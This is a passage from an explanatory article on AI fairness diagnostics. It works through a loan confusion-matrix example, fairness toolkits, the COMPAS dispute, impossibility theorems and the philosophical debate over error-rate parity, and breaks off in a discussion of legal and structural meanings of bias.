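# Fairness diagnostics for non-experts: statistical and political meanings of bias in AI

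## What a fairness diagnostic measures and who has to read it

Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra medical care. These models learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. They can carry old discrimination forward, and they can work less well for some groups than for others. Since the late 2010s, companies and universities have published free software packages, called fairness toolkits, that check for such differences. A fairness diagnostic is the automated report that a toolkit produces. It shows how a model's decisions or errors differ between groups, such as women and men, or between similar individuals. Each formula in the report is a fairness measure, which technical papers usually call a "fairness metric".

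The word "bias" has two meanings in discussions of AI fairness. Engineers who read a diagnostic use it to mean statistical bias, a measured difference between groups in a model's outputs or errors. People who protest against a system often mean political bias, which is when the system wrongs someone through discrimination, unjust institutions or unequal power. A diagnostic measures only statistical bias. Working through one example by hand makes it easier to judge how relevant its results are to political bias, and requires nothing harder than division.

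### A loan model and its four-way table

A lender might use a model to make yes-or-no decisions on loan applications. Most fairness research concerns decisions of this type. *How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler) surveyed 312 articles that tested or discussed fairness on real data, and 90.1% of them dealt with yes-or-no prediction. The model typically gives higher scores to applicants who seem more likely to repay. The lender then picks a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and approves everyone above it. Raising the threshold turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid.

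Every applicant then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model approved them and whether they would repay. Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. Approval counts as the "positive" decision, so an approved applicant who defaults is a false positive, and a refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, and in group B, 400 would. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. In both groups the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not.

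| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would default, refused | 320 | 480 |
| All approved | 560 | 440 |

Unlike in the example, a real lender can only estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, because it observes repayment only from people who received a loan. In other fields, the recorded outcome is itself unreliable. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the case of arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and a resident without a record may have committed a crime without being caught.

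### Four measures from one table

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P is a share of people, and the vertical bar means "among".

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The model approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. Toolkits express the gap as a difference, here 12 percentage points, or as a ratio, here 440/560 = 0.786. Many users compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold that fairness software adopted from US employment practice. The loan model falls just short, and eight more approvals in group B would bring it to exactly 0.8, so very few approvals can decide whether a model meets the threshold. Some dashboards treat a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Fairlearn's *Common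 fairness metrics*, a guide for users of one of the main toolkits, cites the four-fifths rule as a very common misuse.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly qualify, and requires that the model approve them at the same rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here that means 480 of 600 in group A and 320 of 400 in group B, or 80% in both. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who do not qualify:

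P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The model wrongly approves 80 of 400 in group A and 120 of 600 in group B, which is 20% in both groups. It therefore satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed these two measures because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and approving people at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect model. If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 600 in group A and 400 in group B, a ratio of 0.667, which is worse than the error-prone model's 0.786. Whether that counts against the measure depends on why the base rates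 differ. Someone who thinks past injustice produced the difference may well want a measure that reflects it.

Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome. Among approved applicants, equal shares should turn out to repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

In group A, 480 of the 560 approved applicants repay, or 85.7%. In group B, 320 of 440 do, or 72.7%. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds but fails both demographic parity and predictive parity. It seems hard on group B because it approves a smaller share of that group's applicants, but lenient because a larger share of those it approves default. A short proof shows that equal error rates always produce unequal repayment rates among approved applicants when base rates differ and the model approves some people who would default.

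Even with the measure fixed, the verdict can depend on whether an analyst compares groups by difference or by ratio, and on whether the analyst counts repayments or defaults. Among approved applicants, 72.7% repay in group B and 85.7% in group A. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners commonly accept a difference of up to 10% between groups, and this 13-point gap exceeds that. The ratio of the two repayment rates is 0.85, however, which clears the four-fifths threshold. The default rates are 27.3% in group B and 14.3% in group A, a ratio of 1.91. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) passes ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 (1/0.8), so the same loans fail by a wide margin when the analyst counts defaults.

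The names of the measures can also confuse readers. Luo and colleagues call predictive parity the "outcome test". *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes equal opportunity as similar percentages of correct predictions among the people the model predicts to be positive, but that is the definition of predictive parity. A reader who took that wording literally would conclude that the loan model fails equal opportunity, when it actually passes. Checking which people form the denominator (all applicants, those who would repay, or those approved) is safer than trusting the label.

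### Comparing similar people and changing one attribute

The measures so far compare averages. Two others work person by person, so computing them requires each applicant's record, not just the four-way table.

Consistency is high when people who resemble each other receive the same decision. For each of n applicants, the software finds the k most similar others, called nearest neighbours, and counts how many of them received the same decision:

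Consistency = (1/n) × Σᵢ (share of i's k nearest neighbours j for whom Ŷⱼ = Ŷᵢ)

A score of 1 means that every applicant got the same answer as all of their neighbours, the applicants counted as similar to them. Someone has to decide how much a gap in income should count relative to a gap in age or a different postcode, and Kusner and colleagues note that this takes knowledge of the field which statistics cannot supply. If postcode weighs heavily and the two groups live in different districts, most people's neighbours will belong to their own group, and a model could refuse everyone in one district and still score close to 1.

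The attribute-flip test changes one attribute in a person's record, such as sex, holds everything else fixed, and runs the model again. The result is the share of people whose decision changes:

Flip rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ, gᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ, gᵢ′)]

Here f is the model, xᵢ is the rest of the person's record, gᵢ is the person's group and gᵢ′ is the other group. The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree. The model passes if its flip rate is zero.

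Many interfaces label this test "counterfactual fairness", a name that belongs to a more demanding idea. Kusner and colleagues, who defined counterfactual fairness, compare the actual decision with the one that the person would have received had he or she belonged to the other group all along:

P(Ŷ(G←a) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(G←b) = y | X = x, G = a)

The arrow stands for setting the group to a or b and letting everything that group membership influences change with it. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025)

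 illustrates why this matters with a 27-year-old man to whom a model gives a 60% chance of a loan. To find out how a woman in his place would have fared, it is not enough to change the entry for gender, because gender influences other entries in the record as well. The example in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* includes marital status and income among them.

The two tests can give opposite results. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone passes the flip test, because race is not in the model and flipping it changes nothing. But it overcharges members of that race, so it fails the causal definition. If the insurer instead uses both colour and race in a simple linear model, the race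 term cancels out the preference for red that is unrelated to aggressive driving, and Kusner and colleagues show that the prices become counterfactually fair. Flipping race while holding colour fixed now changes the price, however, so the insurer fails the flip test. The causal definition also requires someone to specify first what causes what, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption.

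### What a toolkit does with a dataset

Four toolkits appear repeatedly in the literature. IBM researchers released AI Fairness 360 in 2018, and a University of Chicago group released Aequitas the same year. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. The What-If Tool comes from Google. All four follow much the same core procedure.

1. The user loads a dataset with one row per person and explains what the columns mean. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, have the user name the outcome column, the protected attribute, the value of that attribute that marks the privileged group, and the outcome that counts as favourable. Fairlearn needs only three columns for a basic assessment: true outcomes, the model's predictions and the sensitive feature.
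2. The software splits the rows by group and computes the same quantity for each, such as an approval rate or an error rate. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, call this disaggregated evaluation.
3. It compares the groups by a difference or a ratio. Fairlearn's approval ratio divides the lowest group rate by the highest. In Aequitas the user picks a reference group, which may be the largest group, the one with the lowest value on the measure, or a historically favoured one.
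4. It presents the result as a table, chart or line of text, often with a verdict. Aequitas colours a bar green if the ratio lies inside the permitted band and red if the group fares worse than the reference group.
5. Some toolkits can then adjust the data, the training or the decisions. The What-If Tool can set a separate threshold for each group. In a demonstration that predicted who earns at least $50,000 a year, choosing demographic parity raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women.

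The What-If Tool also lets users edit a single record and rerun the model. In the same demonstration, increasing one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. The tool can also find the most similar person who got the other decision, which it labels a "counterfactual" too. Wexler and colleagues warn that causal research uses the term differently.

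People make most of the consequential choices before the software calculates anything. In an audit of real data by Saleiro and colleagues, a US city wanted to offer help to the 150 people at greatest risk of returning to the criminal justice system, out of about 400,000. Because the programme was meant to help, the team cared most about people the model missed. Among those it did not select, it should have flagged 5.6% of African Americans and 3.5% of white people, a measure called the false omission rate. By the same measure, group A would be the disadvantaged one in the loan example, because 27.3% of its refused applicants would have repaid, against 14.3% in group B. To guide the choice of measure, Saleiro and colleagues drew up a "fairness tree", which starts from policy questions such as whether an intervention helps or hurts the people selected.

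They did so after data scientists and policymakers both complained, in trials of Aequitas, that they could not navigate so many measures. Bellamy and colleagues had a similar experience with AI Fairness 360, which offered more than 71 metrics. The first version of its web demonstration let users pick from a handful, and even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming. Putman and colleagues counted 144 distinct measures in the articles they surveyed, but measures built from the four-way table made up 79.6% of all uses. Someone who can read the loan table has therefore seen the kind of counts that most published fairness analyses use.

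Evidence on how widely practitioners use these toolkits is mixed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, finds that practitioners now use them in daily work, often to audit products. *Bita* (2025), which introduces a chat assistant for fairness testing, describes adoption as limited and says few tools are usable enough for ordinary testing workflows. Both may be right, since the review draws on people who already do this kind of work, while *Bita* surveys a much longer list of tools, many of them research prototypes.

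Weerts and colleagues, who develop Fairlearn, write that nobody can guarantee a system's fairness and that an assessment may sometimes lead a team to argue against deploying the system. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* explains that the package mostly applies to two kinds of harm, unfair allocation of opportunities and worse service for some groups, because these are the easiest to measure.

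### The people who read the result

Nearly all of this software is designed for people who build models. A non-expert, meaning a person without training in machine learning, may still know a great deal about lending, hiring or being refused a loan. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes the people around a model by what they know, in what setting they know it and what they want to achieve, rather than on a single scale from novice to expert. This approach is useful here because different readers need different things from the loan table.

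**Decision subjects** are the people the model helps make decisions about. A refused applicant from group B will probably want to know whether the refusal was fair to her and what would have changed it. The table covers groups, not individual applicants. It shows that the model approves creditworthy people in her group as often as those in the other, but she may be one of the 80 whom it wrongly refused. She could get closer to an answer by editing her record in something like the What-If Tool, if the lender gave her access. Decision subjects have also had little part in choosing the measures. Among the 312 articles, Putman and colleagues found none whose fairness analysis included people to whom the algorithm was applied.

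**Staff who use the system**, such as loan officers or recruiters, need to know how often the model is right when it recommends approval, and for whom it goes wrong. A loan officer can read from the table that about one in seven approved applicants in group A will default, and more than one in four in group B. But the officer can't tell from it what to do about the next applicant from group B, and treating that person as a worse risk because of the group average could itself be discrimination. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a recruitment dashboard for such readers and tested it on human resources employees and job seekers. The dashboard uses plainer labels, such as "group balance" for demographic parity and "what-if fairness" for the flip test.

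**Officials** decide whether to buy, permit or keep a system. Saleiro and colleagues expected policymakers to run an audit before accepting a model and to repeat it periodically. An official mainly needs to know whether the model is better than the current arrangement, which requires a second table for the existing process. In the criminal justice audit, the team made this comparison and found the city's existing method more biased than the model. Such comparisons are rare in the literature. In the survey by Putman and colleagues, 88.1% of the articles compared one algorithm with another and only 2.6% compared an algorithm with human judgement. An official may also ask whether the system is lawful, but an approval ratio of 0.786 does not decide a legal case, and Weerts and colleagues rightly keep fairness assessment separate from anti-discrimination law.

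**Journalists** want to know whether a company treats some group worse, and whether they can prove it. The loan table suits them because it requires only decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues point out that often nothing more is public. Getting these data is the hard part. Wexler and colleagues first imagined data journalists, activists and civil society groups among the users of the What-If Tool, then narrowed the audience to people with some machine learning experience, partly because a user needs a trained model and a dataset. Journalists also have to watch for selective reporting, since the lender in the example could truthfully announce equal error rates and leave out the approval ratio.

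**The wider public** includes people who will never apply for this loan but have a say, as voters or customers, in whether lenders should use such models. They are likely to ask why fewer people in group B would repay, and whether anyone should ration credit on that basis. The 40% base rate is an input to the table, and the counts would be the same whether it reflected low wages, discrimination by employers, earlier refusals of credit or a flawed record of who repaid. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that situations that differ in what causes what, and that people might judge quite differently, can produce exactly the same statistics of decision, outcome and group. No measure built from those statistics alone can distinguish such situations.

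## Why fairness measures conflict

The loan model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but its approvals are less reliable in group B. In 2016 a public dispute broke out over COMPAS, a tool with roughly the opposite pattern. Made by a company then called Northpointe, it scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and many US courts consult it on bail, sentencing and parole. Its higher-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but its errors affected the two groups very differently. Journalists called the tool biased and the company denied it, though the main figures on both sides can be correct at the same time.

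### The dispute over COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It treated every score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

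The results fit the same four-way table as the loans, except that the "positive" prediction is now the harmful one. A false positive is someone who got a higher-risk label but had no new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
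| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher score | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labeled 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

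Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare, and defended COMPAS on the basis of predictive parity. About 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labeled higher-risk were arrested again, so the label meant a similar chance of rearrest for both groups. ProPublica accepted that a group with more rearrests would get more high scores, but wanted to look at the tool from the defendants' side. COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants higher-risk, although only 51% were arrested again. It erred in the other direction for white defendants, labeling 35% higher-risk when 39% were arrested again. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

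ProPublica divided by the number of defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided by the number with a higher-risk label. These denominators are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica described its 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the tool had misclassified. That share is 37%, lower than the 41% for white defendants, so the mistake reverses the comparison. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by the wrong group when it defines the false positive rate.

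ProPublica's data also contained a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that it had raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

### An identity that links the measures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the pattern was no coincidence. Her proof needs four quantities for each group:

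- p is the base rate, the share of the group with the predicted outcome.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those people who get a positive prediction. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else who get a positive prediction.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that turn out correct. Predictive parity compares this number.

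A group of N people contains N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1−p) × FPR false positives. For each correct positive prediction there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because that is the ratio of the two shares. Therefore

(1−p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1−PPV)/PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any model.

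In the loan example, where "positive" means approved, group A has p = 0.6, so p/(1−p) is 1.5. Its approvals include 80 defaulters for 480 repayers, a ratio of 1/6. With the TPR of 0.8, the identity gives 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, the 20% already in the table. Now suppose the lender wants group B's approved applicants to repay as often as A's, 85.7% of the time, and still wants to approve 80% of those who would repay. For group B, p/(1−p) is only 2/3, and the false positive rate would have to be

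2/3 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.089

or 8.9%, against 20% in group A. The lender would have to approve about 53 of B's 600 would-be defaulters instead of 120, without losing any of the 320 good borrowers it approves now. That takes a model that tells good risks from bad much better in group B than it does in group A. A lender without such a model could raise the threshold for group B, but it would then refuse more people who would have repaid, and equal opportunity would fail.

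For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while holding PPV at the white level of 59.1%, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups, because allowing even a small difference leaves much more room to bring the error rates closer. Making the error rates fully equal would still require a sizeable gap in PPV. If both groups had the tool's overall error rates (32.4% false positives and 37.4% false negatives), the identity gives a PPV of 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants.

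### The same conflict for risk scores

Many tools report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for such scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
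- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The loan groups make it easy to see why. If ten people score 0.7 and seven of them repay, their scores add up to the number of repayers. Calibration makes this true at every score, so a group's average score must equal its base rate. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. If both are the same in groups A and B, then

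0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 (group A)
0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4 (group B)

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means that every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

When base rates are equal, the two equations become one and have other solutions. The simplest, given by Kleinberg and colleagues, is to assign everyone the shared base rate as their score. This satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a lender distinguish between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judgement too, so a court that dropped COMPAS and relied on judges' own estimates of risk would face the same conflict.

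### From unequal error rates to an unfair model

These results establish that the measures clash, but a clash matters morally only if fairness requires the measures in the first place. ProPublica's charge against COMPAS depends on an inference with three premises:

1. Among defendants with no new arrest, a larger share of Black people than of white people had a higher-risk label.
2. Arrest records correctly show who reoffended.
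3. A fair tool gives people who behave alike the same chance of a harmful label, whatever their group.
4. Therefore COMPAS is unfair to Black defendants.

The gap in labels is measurable, and differences in criminal record do not fully explain it. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

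Arrest records are harder to trust. According to federal figures cited by Chouldechova, the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, every rate in the table may be misleading, including the ones Northpointe relied on. Most of the philosophical debate, however, is about the principle that people who behave alike should have the same risk of being given a harmful label.

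### Coins, rooms and close calls

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for a case in which a plainly fair algorithm violates that principle. In the example, each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm reports the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

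| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm fails equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, although the base rates are equal. Hedden tests eleven criteria, and the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. If the algorithm is fair, unequal error rates cannot by themselves make a model unfair. The argument applies equally to Northpointe's appeal to predictive parity, since the algorithm fails that criterion too.

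*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) had earlier raised an objection that explains why the rooms differ. It argues that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one. Discrimination would then show up near the threshold, where a judge might detain a Black defendant and release an equally risky white one. But error rates also count people far from the threshold. Room A has mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls, so even the best predictor makes more mistakes in room B. The paper calls this the problem of infra-marginality. To equalise the rates, a court would often have to detain some people in one group while releasing riskier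 people in the other.

This is a strong objection to treating equal error rates as a requirement. It is weaker as a defence of any actual tool, because it relies on accurate risk estimates and on mistakes harming everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that both assumptions can be wrong. They add that a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

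Calibration, the one remaining criterion, is a weak safeguard. It could not have failed in the coin example, because the scores are the true chances. Hedden also defends it on the ground that, without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. But Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and therefore scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Calibration also depends on which groups an analyst checks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that only a perfectly accurate algorithm can be calibrated for every group to which people belong.

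### Error rates as a reason to investigate

Hedden concedes that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has a history of oppression because of a room and the rooms do not influence the coins. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is logically correct, but the example leaves out the possibility of learning more, which matters in practice. A coin's label contains everything anyone could know in advance about how it will land, whereas a lender who puts an applicant's risk at 40% could often find out more. The Stanford entry summarises Grant's point that poor people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so the reliable ones among them struggle to prove that they are reliable. It also discusses Lazar and Stone, who consider a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve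 it without unreasonably burdening others. In such cases an error gap can result from poor information that someone could fix. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a direct reply to Hedden, in which Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

The best-developed defence of comparing error rates, Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), predates Hedden's paper. Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She imagines a jury that convicts white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt but convicts Black defendants when guilt is more likely than not. One could describe this double standard by the evidence required, or by how many guilty people the jury lets go for each innocent person it convicts.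 Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. In the loan example, it is 1 for both groups.

Hellman accepts the infra-marginality objection to the extent that unequal ratios do not prove unfairness. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release nearly all of them, and its ratio would be very different from that of a court that tries only strong suspects. But she thinks a gap affecting a group with a history of mistreatment creates a duty to look further, for two reasons. The data may be inaccurate, for instance because of how the police choose whom to arrest, or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. For example, a parole board might correctly predict that prisoners who were abused as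 children are more likely to reoffend. If it keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it adds to the injustice they have already suffered.

Hellman and Hedden disagree less than they first appear to, since Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on the case. With the base rates in the Broward data, any imperfect tool that satisfied predictive parity would have produced unequal error rates, so a gap does little to distinguish a badly designed tool from a carefully designed one. ProPublica's figures were a good reason to investigate the arrest data and how judges used the scores, but they did not show that COMPAS itself was unfair.

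### What could justify a choice of measure

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a fair system treats like cases alike, but they disagree about what makes two cases alike. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm. Someone still has to decide which features those are. If a defendant's later conduct justifies detention, people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to go free, so error rates are the right comparison between groups. If the risk a judge can estimate at the time justifies detention, the same risk threshold should apply to everyone, and error rates may differ between groups. One reason to use risk is that no judge can see later conduct. But a defendant who would not have reoffended still loses his liberty if he is detained, which is a reason to use conduct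 instead.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to ease the conflict by applying both kinds of measure to matched pairs of people who belong to different groups but are otherwise similar. Here too, someone must first decide whether a difference in income, for example, is a legitimate difference between two applicants or part of what race means in their society. Ordinary people's judgements also seem to depend on why a gap exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 participants, who were more willing to accept unequal accuracy when they thought the difference between groups was legitimate. Ben Green, a critic of formal fairness measures, would avoid the conflict by looking beyond the single decision.

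Whether the same error rates are unfair, and to whom, can depend on how a score is used. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum sentence and high-risk defendants the maximum. Suppose these are no jail and twelve months. Among people who would not reoffend, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would then mean that Black defendants spent an average of 2.6 more months in jail than white defendants. If a higher-risk label instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would give more help to Black defendants who did not need it, and the group with more false negatives would have the stronger complaint. The identity holds in both cases. A court or lender can use it to work out what it must give up to equalise a particular rate, but the reason for equalising that rate has to come from what the decision does to people and how the base rates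 came to differ.

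## What bias means in law and politics

Someone who calls the loan model biased might mean that the lender miscounted, that it broke the law, that it is prolonging an old injustice, or that no lender should have so much say over people's lives. Each complaint requires different evidence and implicates different people. Researchers in different fields also focus on different complaints. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews treated fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, while the human sciences articles emphasised history, structural inequality and power.

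| Sense of "bias" | What counts as evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Estimates that tend to miss the true value in the same direction | The analyst who chose the data or method |
| Statistical bias | A gap between groups in a model's decisions or errors | Nobody, until someone explains the gap |
| Direct discrimination | Worse treatment because of a protected attribute | The person or organisation that decided |
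| Indirect discrimination | A neutral rule with unequal effects and no good enough reason | The organisation that uses the rule, even if it meant no harm |
| Structural injustice | The history and combined working of institutions that limit some people's options | Everyone who takes part, to different degrees |
| Unequal power | Who chose the system's purpose and categories, and who could refuse it | Those who own and direct the system |
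| Partisan slant | Different treatment of matching requests from opposite political sides | The company that trained the model |

Political bias covers the four rows from direct discrimination to unequal power.

### Errors of estimation and discrimination in law

An appendix to *How to Shift Bias* gives the statistician's definition. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its expected value and the thing it estimates:

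Bias = E(estimate) − true value

The lender would make this kind of error if it used its past borrowers to estimate how many applicants would repay. Among the people it approved, 85.7% of group A and 72.7% of group B repay. Among all applicants, the shares are 60% and 40%. The estimates are therefore too high by 25.7 and 32.7 percentage points, and they shrink the gap between the groups from 20 points to 13. A larger sample of borrowers would not correct the estimates, because the lender would still see only people it had chosen. An estimate can contain this kind of error without anyone being wronged, and an accurate one can still record a serious injustice.

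Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. If the lender demanded higher scores from women, that rule would prove the case. Otherwise, a claimant might rely on internal messages, or on pairs of applicants who differ only in sex and got different answers. The attribute-flip test produces this paired evidence, but passing it doesn't clear the lender. The bank that scored people by neighbourhood in order to refuse minority applicants would pass despite discriminating on purpose.

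Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, concerns rules that look neutral but burden one group without sufficient reason. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out the traditional test for employment cases under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964:

1. The worker shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity.
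2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

A fairness diagnostic mainly helps with the first step. If a refused applicant from group B brought a similar claim against the lender, they could use the approval ratio of 0.786 as initial evidence and would not have to prove what the lender intended. The lender would reply that its model predicts repayment, which is a legitimate concern for a lender. The applicant would then need to identify another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap, and toolkits can help search for one.

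### Young's account of structural injustice

Some disadvantage has no culprit, not even an unintentional one. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained how this happens in a 2003 lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Her example is Sandy, a white single mother of two. A developer has bought Sandy's apartment building and plans to convert it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. She looks for somewhere closer, but apartments near the mall are too expensive, and most of the suburban ones she could afford are on the other side of the city. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. She has already spent her savings on a down payment for a car when the landlord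 asks for three months' rent as a deposit. She can't pay it, so she may become homeless.

Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice, because she has done nothing wrong and her trouble is not bad luck of the kind that gets someone struck by lightning. Anyone could have predicted a shortage of decent, affordable housing from the way property markets, planning, finance and transport normally work. Yet no one she dealt with mistreated her, and one agent went out of his way to help. Structural injustice is this kind of harm, produced by social processes in which many people take part, mostly while following accepted rules.

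Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings within which people act, and which their actions reinforce. Many people move to suburbs because they think suburbs are safer and more comfortable. This brings better schools and shops to the suburbs and drains resources from city neighbourhoods, which makes the belief more accurate. Sandy shares the preference, so she contributes slightly to the process that prices her out.

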